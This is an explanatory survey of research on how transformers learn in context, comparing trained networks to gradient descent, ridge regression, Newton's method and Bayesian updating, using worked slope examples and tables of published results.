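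Least squares recovers such a function exactly from 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1. With fewer than 20 examples, infinitely many functions fit the data, and least squares conventionally gives the one with the smallest weights. Under this prior, that function is also the posterior mean, and the transformer's predictions stayed close to it too.

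The network can't be getting these results by recalling functions from its training. It was trained on 32 million functions, and Garg and colleagues calculated that even the nearest of them would give an error of about 0.2 on a new task. Training on only 10,000 functions gave similar accuracy, although the nearest of those would give an error of 0.5. The network also worked under moderate changes, such as noisy examples or a query twice the usual size. Transformers trained on other families of functions matched a specialised method for functions that depend on only three of the 20 inputs, and learned small decision trees better than standard tree-fitting methods did. So a transformer can acquire a general procedure for learning a family of functions, but these experiments don't show which procedure it uses.

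### One attention layer can take one gradient step

A simple candidate came from von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. Take a linear model with weights W₀, and let the loss be half the mean squared error over N examples. One gradient step of size η changes the weights by

ΔW = (η/N) × sum over examples of (y − W₀x)xᵀ

and therefore changes the prediction for a query x_q by

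ΔW x_q = (η/N) × sum over examples of (y − W₀x)(x · x_q)

This is a weighted sum over the examples. Each example contributes its prediction error, weighted by the dot product of its input with the query. Attention also computes a weighted sum with weights that come from dot products, but it passes them through a softmax first. Linear self-attention leaves the softmax out. If each example enters as a single vector e = (x, y), called a token, a linear self-attention layer updates every token j by

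e_j ← e_j + P × sum over examples i of (W_V e_i)(W_K e_i · W_Q e_j)

The construction sets the four matrices as follows. Each has one block of rows and columns for x and one for y, and a semicolon separates the rows.

| Matrix | Blocks | Effect on a token (x, y) |
|---|---|---|
| Key W_K and query W_Q | [I 0; 0 0] | Keep x, drop y |
| Value W_V | [0 0; W₀ −I] | Gives (0, W₀x − y), minus the prediction error |
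| Projection P | (η/N) I | Multiplies by the step size |

With these matrices, the layer leaves every x unchanged and adds −ΔWx to every y. The query token starts as (x_q, −W₀x_q), so its second part ends as −(W₀ + ΔW)x_q. Multiplying this by −1 gives the prediction after one gradient step. The query token supplies no key or value because it has no label.

In the slope example, W₀ is 2 and η/N is 1/6. For a query at x = 3, the token starts as (3, −6), which represents a prediction of 6.

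| Example | Prediction error | Key × query | Added to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 3 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 3 × 3/6 = 1.5 |
| (2, 6) | 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 | 2 × 6/6 = 2 |

The prediction rises by 3.5, to 9.5. MAML's single step and the exact posterior mean give the same value.

The layer also changes the labels of the two examples, from 5 to 3.83 and from 6 to 3.67. The old slope of 2 makes the same errors on these new labels as the new slope of 19/6 does on the original ones. A second layer with the same matrices therefore takes a second gradient step, even though the network never stores the new slope explicitly. That step brings the implied slope to 3.36, as it does for MAML.

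The layer also has MAML's weakness. Its step size is fixed in its weights, so it suits this support set but not others.

### Training finds the construction

A construction shows only that suitable weights exist. To see whether training finds them, von Oswald and colleagues trained one linear self-attention layer on tasks with ten input variables and ten noiseless examples. They compared it with the constructed layer, whose step size they tuned on 10,000 tasks. The two layers had the same loss on 10,000 validation tasks. They also differentiated each layer's predictions with respect to the query, which gives the linear model the layer is using, and found that the two models were almost the same.

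Two different algorithms can agree on ordinary data, so the researchers also compared the weights. They first corrected for differences in scale that don't affect the output, such as doubling W_V and halving W_K. The trained matrices showed the same pattern as the constructed ones, and a layer with the average of the two sets of weights had the same loss as either. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces one that performs badly, so this is strong evidence that the trained layer runs the same algorithm as the constructed one.

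The two layers also failed in the same way. When the inputs covered a wider range than in training, both layers' errors rose together, because a step size tuned for small inputs overshoots on large ones. Both also diverged when the researchers applied the same layer repeatedly. Multiplying each update by 0.75 fixed this, and both then reduced the loss steadily over 50 repetitions. The shared failures are more informative than the shared successes, because all reasonable methods agree on problems they can solve.

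All this assumes that x and y arrive in the same token, but text and most other prompts present them one after the other. Von Oswald's group therefore also trained a two-layer network on alternating tokens. Its loss matched that of one gradient step, not two, despite its two layers. Just before the loss fell to that level, the first layer's output at each input began to depend on the next token. This suggests that the first layer copies each label into its input's token and the second takes the gradient step. The copying layer needed a softmax, since training failed with linear attention in both layers.

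The paper calls such networks "mesa-optimizers". Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term mesa-optimization in 2019 for an optimiser that emerges inside a trained network. Here the term means that the forward pass fits a model to the examples in the context by gradient descent, with the squared error on those examples as the inner objective.

### The same step as a meta-learned output layer

Linear attention can fit only linear functions, but a standard transformer block also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token separately. If an MLP comes first, the attention layer can take its gradient step on a linear model of the features the MLP computes. ANIL, the version of MAML that adapts only the output layer, similarly fits a linear model to features that stay fixed during adaptation.

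This allows a direct comparison on MAML's original test problem. Von Oswald and colleagues used the sine waves from the 2017 MAML paper, with ten points from each curve. They trained all the weights of one network, including those of the attention layer. In the other, they fixed the attention layer to the construction, which makes the network a meta-learned MLP whose output layer takes one gradient step on each new curve. The two networks reached the same loss, and their predicted curves looked alike before and after adaptation.

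Both networks started from the same random weights, which may explain some of the similarity between the curves, though it doesn't guarantee equal losses. Their MLPs also receive the label of each example, unlike the feature layers in MAML. Even so, there is almost no distinction here between adapting weights and adapting activations. One gradient step on a linear output layer changes weights if the program stores the result in the layer, and changes activations if an attention layer adds the step's effect to the tokens.

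### Deeper linear networks do better than plain gradient descent

Several linear attention layers could take several plain gradient steps, but training finds something better. von Oswald and colleagues found that trained networks with two or more layers had a lower loss than the same number of gradient steps with tuned step sizes. A variant they call GD++ described these networks well. Besides taking a gradient step, each layer of GD++ changes the inputs:

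x ← (I − γXXᵀ)x

where the columns of X are the inputs in the context and γ is a learned number. In a direction where the loss has curvature λ, the curvature becomes λ(1 − γλ)². If two directions have curvatures 9 and 1, for example, γ = 0.08 changes them to about 0.71 and 0.85. Before the change, a step size small enough for the first direction is far too small for the second. Afterwards one step size suits both.

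The slope example has only one direction, but GD++ still helps because it makes the second step smaller when the inputs carry more information. We measure slopes as differences from the prior mean of 2, so the network starts from zero, and use step sizes of 0.15 and 0.544 in two layers with γ = 0.13.

| Support set | One step of 1/6 | Two layers of GD++ | Exact posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | 2.5 | 3.50 | 3.5 |
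| (2, 6) | 2.67 | 2.80 | 2.8 |
| (1, 5) and (2, 6) | 3.17 | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| (1, 5), (2, 6) and (3, 9) | 4.67 | −2.04 | 3.07 |

Two layers with three fixed numbers reproduce the posterior mean for all three original support sets, which no single step size can do. A larger support set falls outside the range these numbers suit, and the two layers then give a much worse answer than the single step. A network can therefore be nearly Bayesian over its training range without containing a formula that works beyond it.

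The evidence for GD++ weakens as networks get deeper. In two-layer networks that use the same weights in both layers, the trained weights match the construction, and averaging the two sets of weights leaves the loss unchanged. In five-layer networks with separate weights for each layer, the predictions match GD++ closely, but only after the researchers tuned a step size and a γ for each layer, ten numbers in all. Averaging the trained weights with the construction no longer worked with their simple correction for scale.

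### Why one layer settles on a preconditioned step

A preconditioned gradient step multiplies the gradient by a matrix, which gives each direction its own step size. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that one such step is the best a single linear attention layer can do on Gaussian linear regression without noise. If the inputs have variance λ in some direction and there are n examples, the optimal step size in that direction is

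1 / [(1 + 1/n)λ + (sum of the variances in all directions)/n]

With ten examples and two directions with variances 9 and 1, the step sizes are 0.09 and 0.48. For very long contexts they approach 1/λ, which would fully correct for the difference in variance. The second term keeps the steps smaller when there are few examples, because a short context gives unreliable information about each direction. When all directions have the same variance, the result reduces to the plain gradient step of the construction.

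For Garg and colleagues' problem, the formula gives the best single gradient step an error of 21/41, or 0.51, after 20 examples and 21/61, or 0.34, after 40. Their 12-layer transformer reached 0.02 and 0.0006, so it must have been doing much more than one gradient step.

Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, proved that gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the optimum from a suitable starting point. They also showed that, given enough examples, the trained layer tolerates noisy labels and unusual queries, but not a change in the distribution of the inputs. If all the inputs in a long context become three times as large, the estimated weights come out about nine times too large, because the layer still divides by the variance of the training inputs. Training on contexts with many different input distributions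 doesn't fix this in a single linear layer. Large nonlinear transformers coped better in their experiments.

More examples at test time don't fully correct the layer's estimate either, because the layer has learned a good compromise for contexts of one length. If it was trained on contexts of 40 examples, each with 20 standard Gaussian inputs, its estimate approaches only 40/61, about two thirds, of the true weights as the test context grows. A Bayesian estimate would converge on the true weights.

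The theory is weaker for deeper linear networks. Ahn and colleagues found weight settings at which the gradient of the training loss is essentially zero and the network runs preconditioned gradient descent, or GD++ when all input directions have equal variance. They did not prove that these settings give the lowest loss, and they showed that others exist. In their experiments, three-layer networks reached such settings, with a loss close to zero, though the researchers restricted the weights to the form the theory covers.

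### Full transformers agree with least squares and ridge regression

Practical transformers have softmax attention, MLPs and more layers. In *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) trained such networks on linear functions of eight variables and compared their predictions with those of several standard methods. On noiseless data, their best network, which had 16 layers, agreed with least squares at almost every number of examples, with a normalised squared difference below 0.01. One gradient step, one pass of gradient descent through the examples, and averaging the nearest examples all matched the network's predictions clearly less well.

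The researchers then added noise of variance σ² to the labels and drew the weights from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². Least squares is no longer the best estimator in this case. The posterior mean is the ridge regression estimate, which minimises

sum of squared errors + (σ²/τ²) × squared length of the weight vector

This Bayesian ridge penalty described the transformer best for every combination of noise and prior variance tested. In the slope example, the penalty is 1 and applies to the distance from the prior mean, as in implicit MAML. The transformer's weights can therefore encode how noisy the labels usually are, and its predictions adjust for that noise by the right amount.

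Smaller networks behaved differently. On noiseless data the researchers found three regimes:

- With one layer, a single gradient step was the closest match, though not a close one.
- With two to four layers, ridge regression fitted best.
- With eight or more, the match was least squares.

The ridge regression in the middle regime may arise because a shallow network has too few layers to reach the least-squares solution. Stopping early would then act much like a ridge penalty, as it does in MAML. These data had no noise, so the ridge regression isn't a Bayesian response to it.

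### A recursive Bayesian update in a transformer

Akyürek and colleagues also proved that a transformer could run either of two algorithms, using a fixed number of layers for each step. The first is gradient descent on one example at a time. The second uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix when one example changes it. If P is the inverse before the example x, the formula gives

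new P = P − P x xᵀ P / (1 + xᵀ P x)

When P starts as the prior covariance and the noise variance is 1, this is the Kalman filter's variance update. In the slope example it takes P from 1 to 1/2 and then to 1/6, as the filter did. A transformer built this way would be a Bayesian filter in its internal calculation as well as in its predictions. Its activations would have to hold a matrix of d² numbers, where d is the number of input variables, while the gradient construction needs only a multiple of d.

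The trained networks probably don't use this construction. Processing the examples one at a time would require at least one layer per example, but the 16-layer network handled up to 40 examples. Networks also came close to ridge regression with 16 activations per token for eight variables and 32 for sixteen, fewer than the d² that the construction uses.

To look for intermediate results, the researchers trained small probe networks to read quantities from the activations of a transformer that had learned four-variable problems. The probes could recover the sum of the products xy from about layer 7 and the least-squares weights from about layer 12. Recovery was much worse in a control network trained on a single fixed function, so the probes weren't just doing the regression themselves. But gradient descent from zero, ridge regression and least squares all start by computing the sum of xy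 (17 in the slope example). The probes therefore show that the network builds up a solution in a sensible order, but not which of these algorithms it follows.

### How fast the layers converge

Many iterative methods converge to the least-squares solution, so identifying which one a transformer runs means examining its intermediate estimates. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, trained a 12-layer transformer on Garg and colleagues' 20-variable problem and fitted a separate output layer to the activations at each depth. They could then compare each layer's predictions with the successive estimates of known algorithms.

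One of these was an iterative form of Newton's method, a second-order method, meaning that it uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient. Write S for the sum of xxᵀ over the examples. The method improves an estimate M of the inverse of S by repeating

M ← 2M − MSM

and multiplies M by the sum of xy to get the weights. In the slope example S is 5, so M should approach 0.2. The table starts from M = 0.1 and compares the result with gradient descent that starts from a slope of zero.

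| Newton iterations | M | Slope, 17M | Gradient steps of size 0.1 for the same slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 1.70 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 2.55 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1875 | 3.19 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.1992 | 3.39 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.2000 | 3.40 | 16 |

Each Newton iteration squares the remaining relative error, while each of these gradient steps only halves it. The equivalent number of gradient steps therefore doubles every time. (Both methods approach the least-squares slope of 3.4, not the posterior mean.)

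The transformer's progress across layers resembled that of Newton's method. Between layers 3 and 9, each additional layer corresponded to about three more Newton iterations. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially, and some single layers corresponded to hundreds of steps. Fu and colleagues also tested inputs with variance 100 in half the directions and 1 in the other half, choosing new directions for each context so that no fixed preconditioner could help. On these inputs, gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, but the transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as for the easier inputs.

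This rules out plain gradient descent, with one step per layer, as a description of these networks, but it doesn't single out Newton's method. BFGS, another second-order method, followed the transformer's layers equally steadily, and the researchers claim only that the network approximates some second-order method. They also proved that a transformer can run k Newton iterations in k + 8 layers, but their construction does one iteration per layer, while the trained layers did about three.

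The result is also closer to the gradient-descent account than the title suggests. In GD++, every layer replaces the curvature λ with λ(1 − γλ)², so the highest power of the curvature triples from layer to layer. In Newton's method it roughly doubles, and in plain gradient descent it rises by one. GD++ therefore shares the exponential growth that lets Newton's method converge so quickly. In a footnote, Fu and colleagues mention a 2024 result by Vladymyrov and colleagues that a variant of gradient descent can imitate Newton's method at a second-order rate. The labels "gradient descent" and "second-order" overlap once a layer can transform the inputs as well as the predictions.

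An LSTM trained on the same problem learned a different and worse method. Its error was similar to that of Newton's method after only five iterations, and it fitted recent examples better than early ones, as gradient descent does when it sees each example once. An exact filter for a fixed function would give early and late examples equal weight. For the 20-variable problem, a recurrent network has to keep a large covariance matrix, or something equivalent, in its state. This may be why the LSTM did worse than Mikulik and colleagues' LSTMs, which were almost optimal on much smaller problems.

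### Outside the training range

A transformer that ran least squares would be as accurate on large numbers as on small ones. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, tested this with more than 30 softmax transformers on functions of one variable, f(x) = ax + b. In training, a, b and x came from a standard Gaussian. The table gives the squared error when a and b come from wider Gaussians.

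| Method | Standard deviation 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 attention head | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.1 | 26.9 | 153.2 |
| 3 layers, 4 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 100.4 |
| 12 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.9 | 73.5 |
| 18 layers, 8 heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 64.6 |
| Average of the three nearest examples | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 1.09 | 4.01 |
| Always zero | 2.19 | 7.05 | 19.2 | 52.2 | 199.3 |

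Least squares would have no error anywhere in this table. All but the smallest networks are almost perfect at one or two standard deviations, and deeper networks do better throughout. At ten standard deviations, even the largest network is far worse than averaging the nearest examples.

When a, b and x were drawn from between −5 and 5 in training, the largest possible output was 5 × 5 + 5 = 30. Given examples of f(x) = 9x, the network predicted well until the correct answer reached 30, then kept predicting about 30. For still larger values, its predictions became erratic. Training on a wider range raised this limit but made the network less accurate on small numbers.

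Naim and colleagues conclude that the networks do not perform linear regression, and suggest that they interpolate between stored training sequences instead. The first conclusion is right if "linear regression" means a procedure that works for any numbers. But a regression algorithm with fixed settings can also give correct answers over one range and fail badly outside it, as the two-layer calculation with GD++ does. The flat limit near 30 is harder to explain this way, since gradient steps that overshoot produce very large errors, not a constant. The limit might come from the architecture, because GPT-2-style networks rescale their final activations to a standard size before the output layer. This restricts how large any output can be, whatever algorithm the earlier layers run. The paper acknowledges that its suggestion about stored sequences is still a hypothesis.

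### What the softmax changes

The exact match with a gradient step depends on linear attention. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single softmax layer with one attention head on their regression tasks, it did worse than one gradient step. Adding a second head removed much of the difference. For small dot products a, the softmax weights are approximately proportional to 1 + a, so a second head can use the opposite sign to cancel the constant. The trained weights showed this cancellation.

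Subtracting one head from the other is an imperfect fix. The softmax also makes each head's weights add up to one, so the subtraction leaves each dot product minus the average over all the examples. That average is small if the inputs are spread evenly around zero, as they were in these experiments. In the slope example, both inputs are positive and the average is 4.5, so the dot products 3 and 6 become −1.5 and 1.5. The prediction then moves down from 6 instead of up to 9.5.

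For classification, softmax attention can have an advantage over linear attention. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, placed five random class centres on a sphere and labelled each point by its nearest centre. Each context contained 100 labelled points and a query. They showed that a linear attention layer can take one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss, starting from zero. A softmax layer can take a step of kernel gradient descent, which replaces the dot product between an example and the query with a similarity that falls off with distance. Dividing by the softmax's denominator adapts the step size to the context, making the step smaller when many examples lie close to the query.

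Trained linear and softmax attention layers both used these solutions, and the softmax layer was more accurate on difficult versions of the task. Removing one ingredient at a time showed that the shape of the similarity function and the adaptive step size both mattered. In linear attention, a labelled point influences predictions in proportion to its dot product with the query, however the classes are arranged, whereas in softmax attention it mainly influences predictions near it, which suits classes that occupy separate regions.

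"Gradient descent" is a loose description of this, however. An ordinary gradient step produces one updated model that answers every query. Here the step size depends on the query, so there is no single updated model. The formula is also a weighted average of the labels, with nearby examples counting most. Statisticians have used this method, called kernel smoothing, since 1964. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that any single step from zero can be read as kernel smoothing. The two readings differ only when several layers successively correct the remaining errors.

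### The algorithm depends on depth, noise and attention

The table lists the algorithm that most closely matches each type of network. All of these networks were trained only on synthetic tasks, so the results don't show whether language models trained on text work the same way.

| Attention | Layers | Task | Closest known algorithm | How close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | Regression, no noise | One gradient step, preconditioned if input variances differ | Weights match; proved optimal |
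| Linear | 2 or more | Regression, no noise | GD++ | Predictions match; weights match if the layers share them |
| Softmax | 1 | Regression, no noise | One gradient step | Poor with one head, better with two |
| Softmax | 1 | Classification | One kernel step with an adaptive step size | Predictions match |
| Softmax, with MLPs | 2–4 | Regression, no noise | Ridge regression | Best of the methods compared |
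| Softmax, with MLPs | 8 or more | Regression, no noise | Least squares, approached at a second-order rate | Predictions match within the training range |
| Softmax, with MLPs | Best network, chosen by search | Regression with noise | Ridge regression with the Bayesian penalty | Best of the penalties compared |

The Bayesian and gradient-descent accounts are compatible here because one describes the target of the prediction and the other describes how the network computes it. Training with squared error rewards predictions close to the posterior mean, and the network's depth and attention type determine how close it can get and by what steps. With one layer of linear attention, the best approximation to the posterior mean is a gradient step. With many layers, the network nearly reaches the posterior mean, in steps too effective to be plain gradient descent.

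These results concern only the predicted values. Akyürek and colleagues probed the network for the sum of xy and the fitted weights, but not for the covariance that a filter uses, so their probes don't show whether the network represents that covariance.

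## Whether in-context learning in large language models is gradient descent (from 2022)

Large language models mostly train on ordinary text, so they may not use the algorithms found in small transformers trained on regression. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) nevertheless argued that in-context learning in GPT models is implicit fine-tuning. According to the paper, attention to the examples in a prompt has the same effect as computing gradients from them and applying those gradients to the model's weights.

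### From linear attention to implicit fine-tuning

The argument starts with a linear layer that has weights W₀ and learns by gradient descent. Each example adds to the weights the product of an error signal e_i and the example's input x_i. For a new input x, the layer then outputs

(W₀ + sum of e_i x_iᵀ) x = W₀x + sum of e_i (x_i · x)

The last term is linear attention, with the old inputs as keys and the error signals as values. Dai and colleagues apply this equation in reverse. They drop the softmax from an attention head and separate the tokens of the examples from those of the query text. For an attention query q, the head's output becomes

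(W_zero + ΔW) q, where ΔW = sum over example tokens of (W_V x_i)(W_K x_i)ᵀ

W_zero is the same sum over the tokens of the query text, which is the only text the head would have if the prompt contained no examples. Dai and colleagues call the values W_V x_i "meta-gradients".

The algebra is correct for linear attention, but it doesn't show that the values are gradients. The e_i are the errors of a known loss in the original equation, but in the reversed one they are whatever the value matrix produces. For example, two heads could read the slope example with x as the key. If one head's values are the prediction errors 3 and 2, its ΔW is 7, which is in the direction of MAML's gradient step. If the other's values are also x, its ΔW is 5 whatever the labels are. Both heads fit the formula, so the case for implicit fine-tuning depends on experiments.

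Dai and colleagues used two pretrained GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, and six text-classification datasets. They compared the results of putting up to 32 labelled examples in the prompt with the results of fine-tuning the model on the same examples, in the same order, with one gradient step per example. The fine-tuning changed only the key and value matrices.

| Measure, averaged over six datasets | 1.3B | 2.7B | Baseline |
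|---|---|---|---|
| Share of fine-tuning's corrections that in-context learning also made | 85.6% | 89.4% | None |
| Similarity of the changes in attention outputs | 0.19 | 0.23 | About 0 for random changes |
| Similarity of attention within the query text | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.34 and 0.36 before fine-tuning |
| Rank correlation of attention to the examples | 0.19 | 0.21 | About 0 for random attention |

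The strong result in the first row is hard to interpret. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, the smaller model was right 70.5% of the time without examples, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with examples in the prompt. In-context learning must therefore have corrected at least three quarters of the original mistakes, so it was bound to share many of fine-tuning's few corrections. The large difference in accuracy also counts against the claim that the two procedures do the same thing. The similarities in the remaining rows are above chance but mostly weak.

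Dai and colleagues also tested an attention layer that adds a running average of earlier values, by analogy with momentum in gradient descent. It raised average in-context accuracy from 51.9% to 54.7%. They count this as further support, but the running average also favours recent tokens, and they note that this is known to help language models anyway.

### Untrained models score about as well

A random vector is a weak baseline, because two procedures that feed the same text through the same network could produce similar changes for reasons unrelated to learning. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the comparison on untrained networks, which can't learn in context.

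Deutch and colleagues first corrected two of the measures. Dai and colleagues had scaled every attention output to the same length before subtracting the output without examples. This leaves some of the original output in both differences, which makes them look alike. Deutch and colleagues calculated that two unrelated random changes, each about 1.7 times as long as the original output, would have a similarity of 0.25, which is higher than either average in the table. Without the scaling, the smaller model's average fell from 0.19 to 0.10. The second measure, the similarity of attention within the query text, came mostly from the pattern that was there before either procedure, so they compared the changes in attention instead.

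These are the averages over the five datasets on which they tested untrained networks.

| Network | Changes in attention outputs | Changes in attention within the query text |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Only embeddings and normalisation layers pretrained | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Untrained | 0.09 | 0.15 |

Pretraining makes no difference to the first measure, so the similarity it measures can't be a sign of a learned algorithm. The pretrained model scores higher overall on the second measure, but much of the difference comes from one dataset, where it scored 0.31 and the untrained network scored 0.05. The untrained network scored slightly higher on two of the five datasets.

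Deutch and colleagues also gave a reason to expect a poor match. In a forward pass, the examples' effect on a layer depends only on the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning, the layer's gradient comes back from the output through all the layers above. They tried a version of gradient descent without this mismatch, in which each layer makes its own prediction of the next token and learns only from that prediction's error. Over all six datasets, the two corrected similarities rose from 0.10 to 0.17 and from 0.27 to 0.34. Both similarities are still low, and the researchers couldn't rule out that the method scores better only because its gradients are larger.

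They add that "gradient descent" has two meanings in the literature. Dai and colleagues mean updates to the language model's own weights, with the gradient passing through the whole network. In the constructions of von Oswald and colleagues and of Akyürek and colleagues, the gradient is that of a small linear model that exists only in the activations. The re-test is good evidence against the first kind of gradient descent but provides little evidence about the second.

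### What some weights can do and what pretrained weights do

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2024) distinguishes two hypotheses. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights carry out gradient descent in the forward pass. The second is that the weights produced by pretraining on text do so for any well-defined task. The regression experiments support only the first. An Alignment Forum post, *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, complained that the abstract by von Oswald and colleagues seemed to be about models like GPT, when the paper studied small models on toy problems. In a comment on a summary on the same site, *Paper transformers learn in context by gradient descent*, von Oswald limited the claim to the paper's simple problems and said that a test on pretrained models was still to come.

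Shen and colleagues argue that real weights look nothing like the constructed ones. If x and y each take up 4,096 numbers, the size of a token's vector in LLaMa-7B, the constructed key and query matrices each have 8,192 rows and columns but only 4,096 nonzero entries. More than 99.99% of each matrix is then zero, as is about 75% of the value matrix. LLaMa-7B's matrices had a much smaller share of zeros, even when Shen and colleagues counted small weights as zeros.

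This is weaker evidence than it seems. Rotating the token space, and the matrices to match, gives a network that has hardly any zeros but computes the same thing. Nothing in pretraining would favour the one rotation in which x and y occupy separate coordinates. Rank would be a fairer comparison, because rotation doesn't change a matrix's rank and the constructed key matrix ignores half of the dimensions.

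Another objection is that the construction divides by the number of examples N, which fixed weights can't know in advance. Softmax attention partly answers this, because its attention weights add up to one, so it averages over however many examples there are. Shen and colleagues also followed GPT-J, a model with six billion weights, between training steps 310,000 and 380,000. Its weights kept changing while its ability to learn in context stayed about the same. Many different sets of weights must therefore support in-context learning, though they could all run the same algorithm.

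### Comparing the outputs directly

Shen and colleagues then compared what LLaMa-7B predicts after reading examples with what it predicts after fine-tuning on them. They used one to eight examples from four classification datasets and fine-tuned for up to 200 passes at several learning rates. They compared the outputs in three ways:

- Accuracy is the share of queries for which the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is the correct label.
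- Token overlap is the share of the ten most probable tokens that two outputs have in common.
- Overlap cosine similarity compares the probabilities of those shared tokens and lowers the score for the rest. If seven of the ten tokens agree, it can be at most 1/√3, or 0.58.

With four examples from AGNews, a set of news articles sorted by topic, fine-tuning was less accurate than in-context learning. On the other two measures, in-context outputs for two orders of the examples were more similar to each other than to the fine-tuned model's output. The gap stayed about the same across models from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. Fine-tuning also needed many more examples to become accurate.

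| Dataset | Fine-tuning accuracy with 8 examples | With 512 examples |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 49% | 75% |
| CB | 39% | 72% |
| AGNews | 42% | 69% |
| RTE | 36% | 65% |

Shen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning overfits a handful of examples, whereas a model given them in context may recognise a task it has already learned. This explanation fits the accuracy figures well. The two overlap measures are less informative. Most pairs of models fine-tuned with different learning rates and numbers of passes also had little overlap, so a low score can result from different settings of the same algorithm.

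They also fine-tuned only the value matrix of a single layer, in case the implicit model is stored there, and found similar gaps. But this is still gradient descent on the language model's loss, whereas a small model in the activations would have its own loss. Nobody knows where in LLaMa-7B to look for such a model.

### Does sensitivity to order rule out gradient descent?

Batch gradient descent averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order can't affect the result. Language models are sensitive to order. When Shen and colleagues prompted LLaMa-7B with eight AGNews examples in ten random orders, its output probabilities varied much more than they did after fine-tuning on the same ten orders. GPT-J and Qwen-7B behaved the same way. Shen and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is probably not gradient descent.

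The argument counts against batch gradient descent, but it counts equally against exact Bayesian updating, because the posterior also doesn't depend on the order of the examples if they are independent given the task. The slope example shows which methods the argument affects. All gradient steps in the table have size 1/6.

| Method | Slope with (1, 5) first | Slope with (2, 6) first |
|---|---|---|
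| Exact posterior mean | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| One gradient step on both points | 3.17 | 3.17 |
| One gradient step on each point in turn | 2.83 | 3.06 |
| Two layers of gradient steps with causal attention | 3.47 | 3.69 |
| Bayesian filter that expects the slope to drift | 3.07 | 4.00 |

The third row is stochastic gradient descent with a single pass through the data. Deutch and colleagues reply to Shen and colleagues that this method is sensitive to order, and point out that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned this way from the start. Shen and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and found that stochastic gradient descent and Adam, a common variant, were still much less sensitive to order than in-context learning. But they fine-tuned for up to 200 passes, and the sensitivity fell as training went on. The size of the effect also depends on the step size. With steps of 1/4, the two orders in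 the third row would give 3.0 and 3.5.

The fourth row concerns causal attention, used in GPT-style models, where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. This makes no difference with a single layer of gradient steps, because the query comes last and can attend to every example. It matters in a second layer because the first layer has corrected each example's label using only the examples up to that point, so the first example has had less correction than the last. Even a network built from batch gradient steps therefore becomes sensitive to the order of the examples when its attention is causal.

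The last row is a Bayesian filter for a slope that may change between observations, here by a random amount with variance 1, so it rightly gives more weight to recent data. Ordinary text also changes subject, so a model that learned its prior from text could be sensitive to order and still follow Bayes' rule. So could the models trained on Xie and colleagues' artificial documents.

Order sensitivity therefore excludes the versions of both accounts in which order has no effect, and it can't decide between the versions that remain.

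### A direct test of the Bayesian account

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests the Bayesian account using the same property, that the order of the observations doesn't matter. A sequence is exchangeable if every ordering is equally probable. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti implies that a model treats its data as exchangeable exactly when its predictions match those of a Bayesian who assumes the observations are independent draws from an unknown source.

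One consequence, the martingale property, is easy to check. Given the same data, the prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one. Suppose that every x in the slope example is 1 and the first y is 5, so the posterior mean is 3.5. Let the learner generate a second observation from its own predictions and update on it. The gain is 1/3, so a generated value of 6.5 would raise the mean to 4.5, and a value of 0.5 would lower it to 2.5. Averaged over all the values the learner might generate, the mean stays at 3.5. If the average drifted, the learner would be gaining information from data it had generated itself.

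Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on simple random sequences. They had each model read some observations and generate many continuations, then compared its drift score with a Bayesian model's. After reading 50 coin tosses, most models passed on continuations of 25 tosses, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more frequent on continuations of 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test on numbers drawn from a Gaussian. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed on sentences stating whether a patient had a symptom and a disease.

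They also measured epistemic uncertainty by how much the estimated coin bias varied between continuations. In Bayesian inference, this spread narrows at a known rate as data accumulate. It narrowed too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few observations. Mistral and the largest GPT-3 came closer to the correct rate. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, may explain why GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.

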